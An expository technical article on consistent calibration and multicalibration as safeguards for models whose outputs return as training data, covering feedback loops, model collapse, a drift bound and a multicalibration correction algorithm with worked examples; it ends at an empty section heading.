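# Consistent calibration and multicalibration as training objectives for models that shape their own data

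## Calibrated predictions and models trained on their own outputs

Researchers have proposed consistent calibration and multicalibration as safeguards for machine-learning models that influence their own future training data. A learning algorithm has consistent calibration when its models' outputs have the same statistics as their training data. A predictor is multicalibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. Both properties extend calibration, an older notion from the study of forecasting, which requires only that events given a 60% chance, for example, happen 60% of the time.

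Both proposals are motivated by the worry that errors compound. A developer trains a model, people use it, traces of that use end up in the next training set, and the developer trains again, so a mistake too small to matter in one round can grow over several. AI-generated text is already common on the public web, a main source of training text for language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable webpages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure of 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, though over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Bestvater and colleagues report the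 pages that a single detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for false alarms and misses. Neither figure is the share of machine-written text in any particular training set, since developers filter what they collect.

### Predictors, labels and losses

The simplest prediction problem has a yes-or-no answer. Each case has features x, such as a day's air pressure or a pupil's attendance record, and a label y, which is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The training examples come from a population of pairs (x, y) called the training distribution. A predictor is a function p that maps the features x to p(x), the predicted probability that y is 1.

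Each case also has a true probability of being labeled 1, the share of 1s among all cases with the same features, but nobody observes it. A forecaster can see that it rained on Tuesday but not whether the chance of rain was 70%. Gopalan and Hu (2025) begin their survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, with the problem that there is no direct way to check whether a predicted probability is right.

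Training gets round the problem with a loss, a penalty computed from the prediction and the label. The squared loss of a prediction v is (y − v)². If the true probability is q, the expected squared loss is

q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v² = (v − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the prediction, and the term before it is zero only when v = q. For example, if the chance of rain is 70%, the expected loss is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. A loss is called proper if its expected value is smallest when the prediction equals the true probability.

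Not all reasonable-looking penalties are proper. The absolute difference |y − v| averages 0.42 for the honest forecast of 0.7 and only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so training on it would produce overconfident predictions. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, is proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if, for every probability v it uses, the outcome occurs in a fraction v of the cases given that probability. The table shows a made-up record of 100 days of rain forecasts.

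| Forecast chance of rain | Days with this forecast | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 90% |

The first and last columns agree in every row, so the forecasts are calibrated. It rained on 50 of the 100 days, so a forecaster who gave a 50% chance every day would also have been perfectly calibrated, but would have told the public only the average. The squared loss is lower for the forecasts in the table, at about 0.10 a day, than for the constant 50% forecast, at 0.25.

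Both forecasts are calibrated, but one is more useful for making decisions. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a person who loses 0.9 by being caught in the rain without an umbrella and 0.1 by carrying one on a dry day. With a calibrated forecast and no other information, the best rule is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. A person who applies this rule to the forecasts in the table leaves the umbrella at home on the 5% days and loses 3.0 over the whole period. With the constant forecast, the same person carries it every day and loses 5.0.

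Training on a proper loss does not guarantee calibrated predictions. A proper loss is smallest at the true probabilities, which are calibrated, but a developer searches only a restricted family of predictors, and the true probabilities may lie outside it. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single feature x, where the true probability is 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression, a standard method that fits a smooth S-shaped curve, cannot match those steps. Its lowest-loss curve rises through the middle stretch, even though the event happens half the time throughout it, so the predictions are badly miscalibrated. The same family includes the constant prediction of one half, which is calibrated but has a higher loss.

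Błasiok and colleagues prove that calibration corresponds to a weaker kind of optimality. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs can lower its expected loss (for a loss whose only minimum is the true probability). If it rains on 75% of the days with a 60% forecast, replacing every "60%" with "75%" lowers the loss. If no such replacement helps, every forecast already matches how often it rains. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that many recent neural networks are well calibrated because a large network can represent such a relabelling itself, so training on enough data should already have found any that helps.

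Informative predictions can also be miscalibrated. Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which gave each pupil in the middle grades a predicted probability of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of roughly 215,000 pupils with what happened later. The scores sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those in the low-risk category graduated on time, against fewer than 70% in the high-risk category. But as probabilities, the scores were consistently too pessimistic, and by different amounts for different pupils. Among pupils who graduated at a rate of about 80%, White pupils had scores around 0.35, while non-White pupils had scores closer to 0.6. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would have reached the White pupils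 before non-White pupils at equal risk. Multicalibration rules out this sort of discrepancy between groups.

### Outputs that return as training data

A model can shape its own data when its outputs are collected as training examples. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) describes a model that tags photos. Some users let the model tag their photos before posting them and others write their own tags. The developer later scrapes photos and tags from the web and retrains the model on them. If the model tends to label female doctors as nurses, the new training data will include those errors, which change the recorded labels but not what the photos show. Taori and Hashimoto note that developers of machine translation and speech recognition had already encountered model-generated material in their training data.

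How much damage this does depends on how the tagger turns its probabilities into a single tag. Under argmax prediction, it always outputs the most probable tag. Under sampling, it draws a tag at random according to the probabilities, so a tag with probability two thirds is chosen about two thirds of the time.

Taori and Hashimoto illustrate the consequence with photos of female healthcare workers that give no clue to the person's job. In the training data, 67% of these photos are tagged "nurse" and the rest "doctor". A model that assigns each one a two-thirds probability of "nurse" is calibrated. With argmax prediction, however, it tags every new photo "nurse", so the nurse share rises to 83% once the dataset contains as many machine-tagged photos as original ones. Another batch of the same size would bring it to 89%. With sampling, about 67% of the new tags are "nurse", so the share stays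 at about 67%.

So calibrated probabilities do not protect the dataset if the rule that turns them into outputs discards the uncertainty. But sampling is less accurate than argmax prediction. If the original tags are correct, argmax is right on two thirds of these photos and sampling on only five ninths, because it assigns some tags to the wrong people. A developer would therefore choose argmax if they cared most about the next user's photo, and sampling if they cared most about the dataset in five years.

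Sampling also preserves the proportions only on average. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die. In ten rolls, there is about a one in six chance that no 2 comes up. Reweighting the die to match those rolls would then give the 2 a probability of zero, and no later round of rolling could bring it back. Larger batches make such accidents rarer, and fresh data from people can repair them. When models retrain repeatedly on generated data, the losses can accumulate into model collapse, in which a model progressively loses the ability to represent the original data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) credits Taori and Hashimoto with the earlier finding that feedback can amplify biases already present in a dataset.

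To measure drift, researchers pick a statistic, such as the share of photos tagged "nurse", and compare its value in the original human-tagged data with its value in the current model's output. The process is unstable if the gap keeps widening with each retraining, and stable if the gap stays under some fixed limit no matter how many times the model is retrained.

### Predictions that change the outcome

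The Wisconsin scores could also affect later data by changing what happens to pupils. The department recommended that schools attend first to pupils in the high-risk category, for instance with tutoring or counselling. If the help works, a pupil with a poor score graduates on time and is correctly recorded as having done so. Perdomo and colleagues call such a high-risk prediction a self-negating prophecy, and the purpose of making it here is to prevent the outcome it predicts. The outcome itself has changed, whereas in the photo example only the record did.

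The changed outcomes can then enter the next model's training data. Every year the department trained new models on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results it knew. The 8th-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on pupils who were in 8th grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and the later cohorts already had risk scores. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of the cutoff and estimate that moving a pupil from the moderate-risk to the high-risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12, so the effect may have been zero. Successful help would also make scores look too pessimistic in hindsight, but an effect of about 5 points near the cutoff is far smaller than the gap between a score of 0.35 and a graduation rate of 80%.

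Predictions can also fulfil themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The high rate makes default more likely.

The concern here is that retraining never settles, because each new model changes the outcomes on which the next one depends. Drift would be a poor definition of failure, since the school may have wanted the dropout rate to move away from its original value. A stylised school, with numbers taken from an example in *Performative Prediction*, shows how retraining can fail to settle. Suppose the model gives every pupil the same dropout probability θ. If θ is at least one half, the school helps everybody and nobody drops out. If θ is lower, the school does nothing and everybody drops out. Starting from θ = 1, the school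 helps, nobody drops out, and retraining with squared loss on that year's data gives θ = 0. The school then stops helping, everybody drops out, and retraining gives θ = 1 again. The cycle repeats forever, and there is no value of θ that retraining would leave unchanged.

The problem disappears if the school responds more gradually, scaling its help to the predicted risk so that a prediction of θ leads to a dropout rate of 0.5 − 0.5θ. Starting from a prediction of 0.5, retraining gives 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.3125, and the predictions converge to one third. A prediction of one third equals the dropout rate it produces, so further retraining doesn't change it.

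### Calibration as a guard

Calibration may help with both problems. When a model's outputs return as training data, they leave the data's statistics unchanged if their own statistics match. Consistent calibration formalizes this requirement, which applies to the outputs as well as to the probabilities behind them. When people act on predictions, calibration might yield a forecast that remains correct after everyone has reacted to it, like the one third in the school example. Economists argued over whether such forecasts were possible long before machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern doubted it in 1928, since publishing a forecast can make it wrong, and that Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved in 1954 that self-consistent forecasts exist. The paper adds an efficient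 method for finding forecasts that are multicalibrated on the outcomes they bring about, but warns that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in those outcomes, much like those of the forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day.

Proofs, controlled experiments and observations of deployed systems can all help show whether the guard works, but they should be weighed separately because they can establish different things. A proof covers every system that meets its assumptions, often over any number of retrainings, but it doesn't show whether a particular photo tagger or school district meets them. In an experiment, researchers can run the same loop twice and change only the output rule, so they know what caused any difference in drift. However, they also choose how much human data enters each round, and the amount on the web may differ. A deployed system has real users and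 real consequences, but researchers can't observe what would have happened in Wisconsin without the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state's warning system ran from 2012 to 2023 without prescriptive guidelines on how schools should act on a score, and nobody systematically collected data on what they did.

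## Consistent calibration and the proof that it limits drift

Taori and Hashimoto prove that consistent calibration limits drift in loops like the photo tagger's, where a model's outputs return as training labels. If the outputs always match the training data on some statistic to within an error δ, then on average the statistic never moves further from its original value than a fixed multiple of δ, no matter how many times the developer retrains. The multiple depends only on the fraction of the new data that people label.

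### The data feedback model

The loop starts with n₀ examples labelled by people. The developer trains a first model f₀ on them and releases it. In each later round, the dataset gains m examples labelled by people and k examples labelled by the latest model, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the full dataset. Examples are never removed, so after t rounds the dataset holds nₜ = n₀ + t(m + k) examples. Training treats them all the same, whether the label came from a person or a model.

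All inputs come from one fixed distribution, whether a person or a model labels them, and people keep labelling the way they did at the start. For the tagger, the kinds of photos people take and their tagging habits stay the same, and only the mix of human and machine tags changes.

Taori and Hashimoto track a tendency in the labels with a bias metric φ(x, y), a number computed from an input and its label. For example, if φ is 1 for the tag "nurse" and 0 for any other tag, its average is the share of photos tagged "nurse". Drift at round t is the difference between the average of φ under human labels and its average under the model fₜ's labels for the same kind of inputs.

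### The definition

Consistent calibration belongs to a learning algorithm, for a given metric φ, input distribution P(x) and dataset size n. The algorithm has the property with error δ if, for every joint distribution Q of inputs and labels whose inputs follow P(x),

|E[φ(x, y) − φ(x, f(x))]| ≤ δ.

Here f is the model that the algorithm produces from n examples drawn from Q, and (x, y) is another draw from Q. The expectation E averages over the training set, any randomness in training, and that other draw. In the photo example, someone could tag the photos in any way and train the tagger on n of them. The share of new photos it tags "nurse" would still have to be within δ, on average, of the share in the tags it learned from.

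Taori and Hashimoto's condition covers every labelling because the inputs stay the same from round to round while the labels change, so the model in round 20 learns from labels that nobody has seen in round 0. A check on the original data alone could pass by luck. Suppose half the photos show people in scrubs, 70% of them tagged "nurse", and half show people in white coats, 30% of them tagged "nurse". Argmax prediction tags everyone in the first group "nurse" and nobody in the second, so 50% of all photos get the tag, as in the data. If 60% of the white-coat photos were tagged "nurse" instead, argmax would tag every photo "nurse", compared with 65% in the data.

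In the example of female healthcare workers, argmax overshoots the 67% nurse share by 33 percentage points. Its δ is larger, because argmax would also output only nurses for a dataset with barely more nurses than doctors, an error of almost 50 points. Sampling from correctly learned probabilities has a δ of zero. More generally, if the model's probabilities differ from the data's by at most δ in total variation distance (the largest disagreement about the probability of any event), then every metric that ranges from 0 to 1 differs by at most δ between the sampled outputs and the data.

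The property concerns what the model outputs and not the probabilities it reports. A classifier that reports no probabilities can therefore qualify too, and the conjecture of distributional generalization implies that some do. Taori and Hashimoto named the property consistent calibration in their 2022 preprint and renamed it uniform faithfulness in the 2023 version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, with the same definition. (Research on how to measure calibration error uses "consistent" in an unrelated sense.)

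### The proof

Let bₜ be the dataset's gap at round t, the distance between its average of φ and the average under human labels. The first dataset has only human labels, so b₀ = 0.

By the definition, the new model adds at most δ to the gap of the data it learned from, so its outputs have a gap of at most bₜ + δ.

The next dataset has three parts. The old examples carry the gap bₜ₋₁, the m new human examples carry none, and the k new model-labelled examples carry at most bₜ₋₁ + δ. Weighting each part by its share of the nₜ examples gives

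bₜ ≤ (nₜ₋₁/nₜ) bₜ₋₁ + (k/nₜ)(bₜ₋₁ + δ) = (1 − m/nₜ) bₜ₋₁ + (k/nₜ) δ.

So human labels shrink the gap by a fraction m/nₜ and model labels add kδ/nₜ. The two effects balance when the gap is kδ/m. If bₜ₋₁ is no larger than that, the right-hand side is at most kδ/m − kδ/nₜ + kδ/nₜ, which is kδ/m again. The gap starts at zero, so it can never pass kδ/m. The model's outputs add one more δ, which gives the theorem:

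drift ≤ kδ/m + δ = ((m + k)/m) δ.

The dataset's gap B would stop changing if each new batch had the same gap. A fraction k/(m + k) of the batch comes from the model, with gap B + δ, and the rest has no gap, so this requires B = (k/(m + k))(B + δ). Solving for B gives the same limit, kδ/m.

The limit can take a very long time to reach, because each round's additions make up a smaller share of the dataset than the last round's did. Taori and Hashimoto also give the exact sum from applying the inequality round by round. The last column of the table shows its value after 90 rounds, for an initial dataset ten times the size of one round's additions.

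| Share of new labels from the model | Limit on the dataset's gap | Limit on the outputs' gap | Outputs' gap after 90 rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | δ | 2δ | 1.7δ |
| 80% | 4δ | 5δ | 2.5δ |
| 95% | 19δ | 20δ | 3.0δ |
| 100% | none | none | 3.3δ |

For example, if the error is 1 percentage point and 80% of the labels come from the model, the nurse share in the outputs could eventually end up 5 points from its original value, but it could move at most 2.5 points in the first 90 rounds.

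When m is zero, the simple formula divides by zero, so only the exact sum is useful. It becomes δ times 1 + k/n₁ + k/n₂ + … + k/nₜ, which grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Every tenfold growth of the dataset adds about 2.3δ. The bound has no ceiling, but it grows slowly because the old human examples are diluted but never removed. If a developer discarded the old data each round and trained only on the latest outputs, each round could add a full δ, for a bound of 91δ after 90 rounds.

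Taori and Hashimoto assume that δ does not increase as the dataset grows. They say this isn't guaranteed but is common in practice, especially if developers retune the regularization (the settings that restrain overfitting) for each dataset size. The bound then uses the first, largest δ throughout, so it can be very loose when later models match their data better. If δ fell in proportion to 1/√n, for example, the sum would converge even without new human labels.

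In practice nobody can test every labelling to find δ, so Taori and Hashimoto use the first model's error on the original data, which they acknowledge is only a lower bound. The gap can be large for argmax, as in the nurse example, where this estimate is 33 points and the true value is almost 50.

### An average can hide what happens in a single run

A more serious weakness is that the theorem averages over runs of the whole loop before measuring the gap. If the nurse share rises by 20 points in half of all runs and falls by 20 in the other half, the average drift is zero, but a developer, who gets only one run, will still see a drift of 20 points.

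The problem appears even when δ is zero. Suppose a tagger learns the nurse share of its dataset perfectly, tags n new photos by sampling, and then learns from those n tags alone. If it happens to produce 70% nurses instead of 67%, the next round starts from 70%, and nothing corrects the error. Eventually a batch consists entirely of one tag, and the other is lost for good. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that every run ends this way, and that the probability of each ending equals the tag's initial share. So about two thirds of runs end with all nurses and one third with all doctors. The average over runs is still 67%, as the theorem requires, even though each run ends at 0% or 100%.

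This is the simplest case of model collapse. Biologists call the same process genetic drift, the loss of variants in a finite population because chance affects which members reproduce. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) uses the biologists' measure of variety, the probability that two random draws differ. On average, this probability is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, where n is the number of tags per round. It halves in about 69 rounds with 100 tags a round, and in about 6,900 with 10,000. Rare labels are more likely to disappear. Suresh and colleagues prove that a label with λ copies in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). This bound is 63% for a label with ten copies after ten rounds, and over 99.99% for one with a thousand copies after a hundred rounds.

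Keeping the old data changes the outcome. If the tagger adds one sampled tag at a time to a dataset that retains everything, the process is Pólya's urn, a classic model in which someone draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of each colour settles at a value that differs from run to run. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle at any share between 0 and 1. The early draws have less effect when the urn starts with more balls. If the dataset starts with 67 nurses and 33 doctors, the final share has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If it starts with 50,000 photos in the same proportion, the standard deviation is about 0.2 points.

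The variance objection is therefore much weaker for large accumulated datasets than the first example suggests. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) calculates the run-to-run variance of an average, such as the nurse share, when every round adds a batch as large as the first. If all batches after the first come from the model, the variance rises towards π²/6 times its original value, an increase of about 64%. A developer whose first dataset was large enough to estimate the nurse share precisely would hardly notice this increase, but might notice it for a tag with only five examples in that dataset.

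The theorem's proof also simplifies the loop by treating each training set as a fresh draw from the current mixture of human and model labels, whereas the actual loop keeps the same examples and adds to them. Taori and Hashimoto expect the difference to be small for large datasets.

### How much human data a run needs

New human labels can correct a run that has wandered. How well they do so depends on whether the developer keeps the old data.

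*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses language models that learn from a mixture of human text and their own output. To isolate the effect of the mixture, it assumes unlimited data and perfect fitting, so δ is zero and there is no sampling noise. If the developer discards old data and a fraction λ of each new training set comes from the latest model, any initial error is multiplied by λ each round. With 80% model output, an error of 10 percentage points falls to about 1 point in ten rounds. With only model output, the error does not shrink.

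If the developer keeps all the data, each round multiplies the error by 1 − m/nₜ instead. This is the same factor as in the proof above, and it approaches 1 as the dataset grows. With 80% model labels and an initial dataset worth ten rounds of additions, an error of 10 points is still 6.4 points after 90 rounds. Hardt shows that the error eventually vanishes if people supply any fixed share of the additions, and even if that share shrinks, provided the sum of m/nₜ over all rounds is infinite.

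In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) reach the same condition with sampling noise included. They study a model that estimates the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from an accumulating dataset, without knowing which points are real. With batches of constant size, the estimates converge to the true values if the share of real data falls like 1/ln t, but not if it falls like 1/√t. Without any new real data, the squared error of the estimated mean stays between one and two times its initial expected value.

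These results describe infinitely many rounds, but the rate matters more to a developer. Turgeman and Tirer, and Amin and colleagues, both find that the squared error of the average falls nearly as fast as it would with real data alone while at most about half of the new data comes from the model, and much more slowly above that. Turgeman and Tirer calculate that halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99%. In their simulations with 20 initial points and 10 more per round, the error at 90% rose by a quarter before it began to fall. So any fixed share of human data prevents collapse in the limit, but that guarantee could be useless over the lifetime of a real system.

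Discarding old data quickly removes the effect of past mistakes but leaves permanent noise. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves for very general kinds of data that a steady supply of fresh samples, however small, keeps the long-run average equal to the real distribution, though individual models remain noisier than models trained only on real data. Gilestro calculates that if people supply m samples each round, and these are a small minority, the model retains 2m/(2m + 1) of the original variety. For m = 10 this is 95%, whether the model supplies two hundred samples or two million.

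Preserving 95% of the variety still allows large swings. With ten human tags a round, the nurse share would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and reducing that to 1 point would take about a thousand tags a round. Rare tags need even more human data. A tag that occurs once in 10,000 photos has only a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 human examples, so a developer who wants the tag to survive must collect human data at that scale every round or deliberately collect examples of that tag.

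Keeping a large accumulated dataset therefore protects a run from bad luck but preserves old mistakes, and discarding older data does the reverse.

Real learners also make systematic errors, so their δ is not zero. Gilestro found that an image generator exaggerated its most common outputs, collapsed faster than it would have through chance alone, and needed about 10% real data rather than the 5% given by the idealised calculation. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) separates four sources of error in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It shows that one of them, truncation, is enough to cause progressive drift even when each round includes fresh real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

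None of these results gives the probability that a developer's own run will fail. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to estimate this probability from measurements of a single round of retraining, for systems that receive a fixed quota of real data each round. Taori and Hashimoto take a similar approach, using the first model's error, but they predict the average drift rather than the probability of a bad run.

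### Where minimising error stalls

In the nurse example, the correct tag is uncertain. Amin and colleagues show that a loop can also go wrong when every input has one correct label and people always supply it. Their example learner uses empirical risk minimisation, the standard approach of choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training set.

The task is to place a cut-off on a line that has three points, −1, 0 and 1. The middle point appears with probability 1/n in a batch of n examples, so for large n the first batch misses it about 37% of the time. The learner then has to guess its label. If it guesses wrong, each time the middle point later appears, the model supplies its own wrong label with probability α and a person supplies the right one otherwise. The learner follows the majority of the labels it has seen. If α is above one half, the wrong labels tend to outnumber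 the right ones, and the probability that they are in the majority at every step from the first appearance onwards is 2α − 1, or 60% when α is 0.8.

At that value of α, the average error is at least 0.075/n in every round. This bound is tiny because the middle point is rare, but on that point alone the error rate, averaged over runs, is at least 7.5%. This is consistent with Taori and Hashimoto's theorem, which limits how far an early error can grow but does not guarantee that it will disappear.

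Amin and colleagues also give a method that avoids the trap. The developer keeps the previous model and compares its outputs with the incoming labels. Any label that disagrees with the model must have come from a person, so the model is wrong there. By learning where these disagreements occur, the developer can drive the error to zero for any α below 1, at a rate of roughly 1/√t. But the method assumes that people never make mistakes. In the nurse example, a human tag may disagree with the model only because the photo is ambiguous, and Amin and colleagues do not resolve such cases.

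### What the theorem assumes about people

The assumption of a fixed input distribution is plausible for a photo tagger, since few people choose what to photograph based on how software will tag it. The assumption fails for a recommender system, which determines what its users see and therefore what they rate. It would also fail for the photo tagger if users stopped posting photos that it tagged badly.

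Fixed human labelling is a stronger assumption. Taori and Hashimoto point out that new products and events change what people photograph and write about, so the original average may become the wrong standard for measuring drift. The model also cannot represent the possibility that people who see thousands of machine tags begin to tag in the same way. If that happens, the m "human" examples each round no longer pull the dataset back, and the effective value of m is smaller than the number of those examples.

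The model also assumes that outputs enter the dataset in constant proportion and that every output is included. Taori and Hashimoto themselves say both assumptions are doubtful, because use of a new technology can grow quickly and people post the outputs they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies that selection. Users of image generators often see several candidates and keep one. If developers retrain only on the kept images, the generator converges on the outputs that users like most, and variety disappears.

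A small user preference can cause large drift even when the tagger's own δ is zero. Suppose the tagger samples two tags for each photo, and a user who sees one "nurse" and one "doctor" picks "nurse" 60% of the time. The nurse share among the kept tags rises from 67% to 71% in one round. If the developer retrained on those tags alone, the share would pass 99% after 18 rounds. The theorem still applies if the user's choice counts as part of the learning algorithm. The combined δ is then 5 percentage points, its value when the dataset is evenly split. If half the new labels come from people who tag independently, average drift stays below 10 percentage points.

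### Preserving a bias that nobody wants

Even preventing drift entirely would only keep the outputs close to the original human labels. If people had wrongly tagged many female doctors as nurses, a consistently calibrated tagger would repeat the mistake at the same rate indefinitely, so a developer might reasonably prefer a model that departs from its data.

Taori and Hashimoto reply that their proof also covers learners that reduce bias. They drop the absolute value from the definition and require the average of φ to be lower in the outputs than in the training data by at least some amount. The same argument then applies with a negative δ, and the reductions accumulate. If the tagger lowered the nurse share by exactly 2 points relative to its training data, and 80% of new labels came from the model, the share in the outputs would approach 57%, 10 points below the human share. They say they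 focused on stability because few deployed systems had extensive bias mitigation.

The reply is right about the algebra, with two qualifications. The guaranteed reduction in any given round comes from the exact sum, not from the simple multiple (m + k)/m, which the loop only approaches over time. The modified definition also cannot hold for every labelling, because no tagger can lower the nurse share of a dataset that has no nurses. It has to be restricted to datasets that still have bias to remove. Nothing in the argument makes the reduction stop at the true share of nurses. A tagger that always lowers the nurse share will continue past that point unless someone knows the true value and tells the algorithm to stop there.

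## Multicalibration and the algorithms that enforce it

Consistent calibration specifies what a model's outputs should look like, but not how to train a model to produce them. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), together with an algorithm that corrects any predictor until it is multicalibrated. They aimed to prevent discrimination and did not consider retraining. But a weaker form of multicalibration, multiaccuracy, is enough to give consistent calibration when a model samples its outputs.

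### Accuracy within groups

Let C be a collection of groups, such as women, men, people under 40 and people over 40. A predictor p is multiaccurate with error α if, for every group G in C,

|E[y − p(x) | x in G]| ≤ α.

In each group, the average predicted probability is then within α of the share of people whose label is 1. Individual predictions can still be very bad. If everyone in a group has a true probability of one half, a predictor that assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest has the right average but is wrong about every person.

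Multicalibration excludes such predictors by checking each prediction level separately. For every group G in C and every predicted probability v,

|E[y | x in G, p(x) = v] − v| ≤ α.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues exempt up to a fraction α of each group, because some levels contain too few people to check. Averaging over the levels shows that multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, with an error of at most 2α. If C includes the whole population as a group, multicalibration also implies ordinary calibration.

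Calibration within a few large groups protects people less than it seems to. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that has little to gain from studying a poor community and gives everyone there the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are perfectly calibrated within the community, yet every qualified applicant there is worse off. Adding the qualified applicants to C as a group would force the lender to distinguish them from the other applicants.

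### Groups that a computation can find

Calibrating a predictor on every possible group would require the true probability for every person, because one of those groups consists of exactly the people whose probability the predictor underestimates. A small sample is not enough to determine those probabilities.

An auditor who has seen the outcomes can also always find a group that the predictor got wrong, such as the borrowers who defaulted. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The city's mayor could complain that the forecasts for the two dry days were far too high, but nobody could have picked out those two days in advance.

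They therefore restrict C to groups that a bounded computation can identify from the features available at the time of prediction. For example, C might contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can identify. Formally, each group has a small circuit that takes a person's features as input and outputs 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. A randomly chosen subset of the population does not qualify, because it usually has no description much shorter than a list of its members.

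Such a collection can still be very large. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, choosing four and a value for each gives about 63 million groups. The groups overlap, and most of them have nothing to do with race, sex or any other legally protected attribute. But the guarantee is limited by the features. If nothing in the lender's data separates qualified applicants from the rest, no circuit can identify them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also say that multicalibration does nothing about unfairness already in the data.

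### The correction algorithm

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Predict 1/2 for everyone.
2. Search for a group in C and a prediction level at which the average error is larger than α, ignoring sets that contain very few people.
3. Shift the predictions of the people in that set by their average error.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

When it stops, every set large enough to check has an average error of at most α, so the predictor is multicalibrated. The proof that it does stop follows the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities p*(x), averaged over the population. Suppose the set contains a share s of the population and the true probabilities there exceed the predictions by d on average. Adding d to those predictions lowers the squared distance by

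s · E[(p* − p)² − (p* − p − d)²] = s(2d · d − d²) = sd²,

where the average E is over the people in the set. If d is negative, the predictions move down and the formula is the same. If a shift takes a prediction below 0 or above 1, the algorithm moves it back to 0 or 1, which can only bring it closer to the truth.

At the start, no prediction is more than 1/2 from the truth, so the squared distance is at most 1/4, and it can never fall below zero. If the algorithm corrects only errors larger than α in sets with at least a share s₀ of the population, it can make at most 1/(4s₀α²) corrections. For errors larger than 5 percentage points in sets of at least 1% of the population, the limit is 10,000 corrections. This limit holds however the true probabilities depend on the features.

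The table shows the algorithm running on a population divided into four equal cells. The collection C contains four groups: women, men, the young and the old.

| Cell | True rate | Start | After correcting by sex | After correcting by age within level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Old women | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Young men | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Old men | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
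| Squared distance | | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

Women have an average rate of 0.7, so the algorithm raises their predictions by 0.2. This shift covers half the population and lowers the squared distance by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Lowering the men's predictions by 0.2 reduces the distance by another 0.02, to 0.01. The predictions are now 0.7 for women and 0.3 for men. Among people at the 0.7 level, the young have a rate of 0.8 and the old a rate of 0.6. Each correction of 0.1 covers a quarter of the population and lowers the squared distance by 0.0025, so four corrections, two at each level, bring it to zero.

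C does not contain young women as a group. The algorithm reaches them anyway, because everyone at the 0.7 level is a woman.

In this population, age makes the same difference for both sexes, so corrections for multiaccuracy alone would have reached the same predictions. Suppose instead that the true rates are 0.9 for young women, 0.5 for old women and 0.3 for all men. The averages for women, men, the young and the old are the same as before, so the predictions 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 are still multiaccurate, although each is off by 0.1. They are not multicalibrated, because women with a prediction of 0.8 have a rate of 0.9.

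Multicalibration can also miss errors in groups outside its collection. If young women and old men have a rate of 0.8, old women and young men have a rate of 0.2, and all four groups are the same size, then a prediction of 0.5 for everyone is correct on average for women, men, the young and the old. The algorithm makes no corrections, even though every prediction is off by 0.3. It would detect these errors only if the collection contained combinations such as young women.

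### Estimated errors and the cost in accuracy

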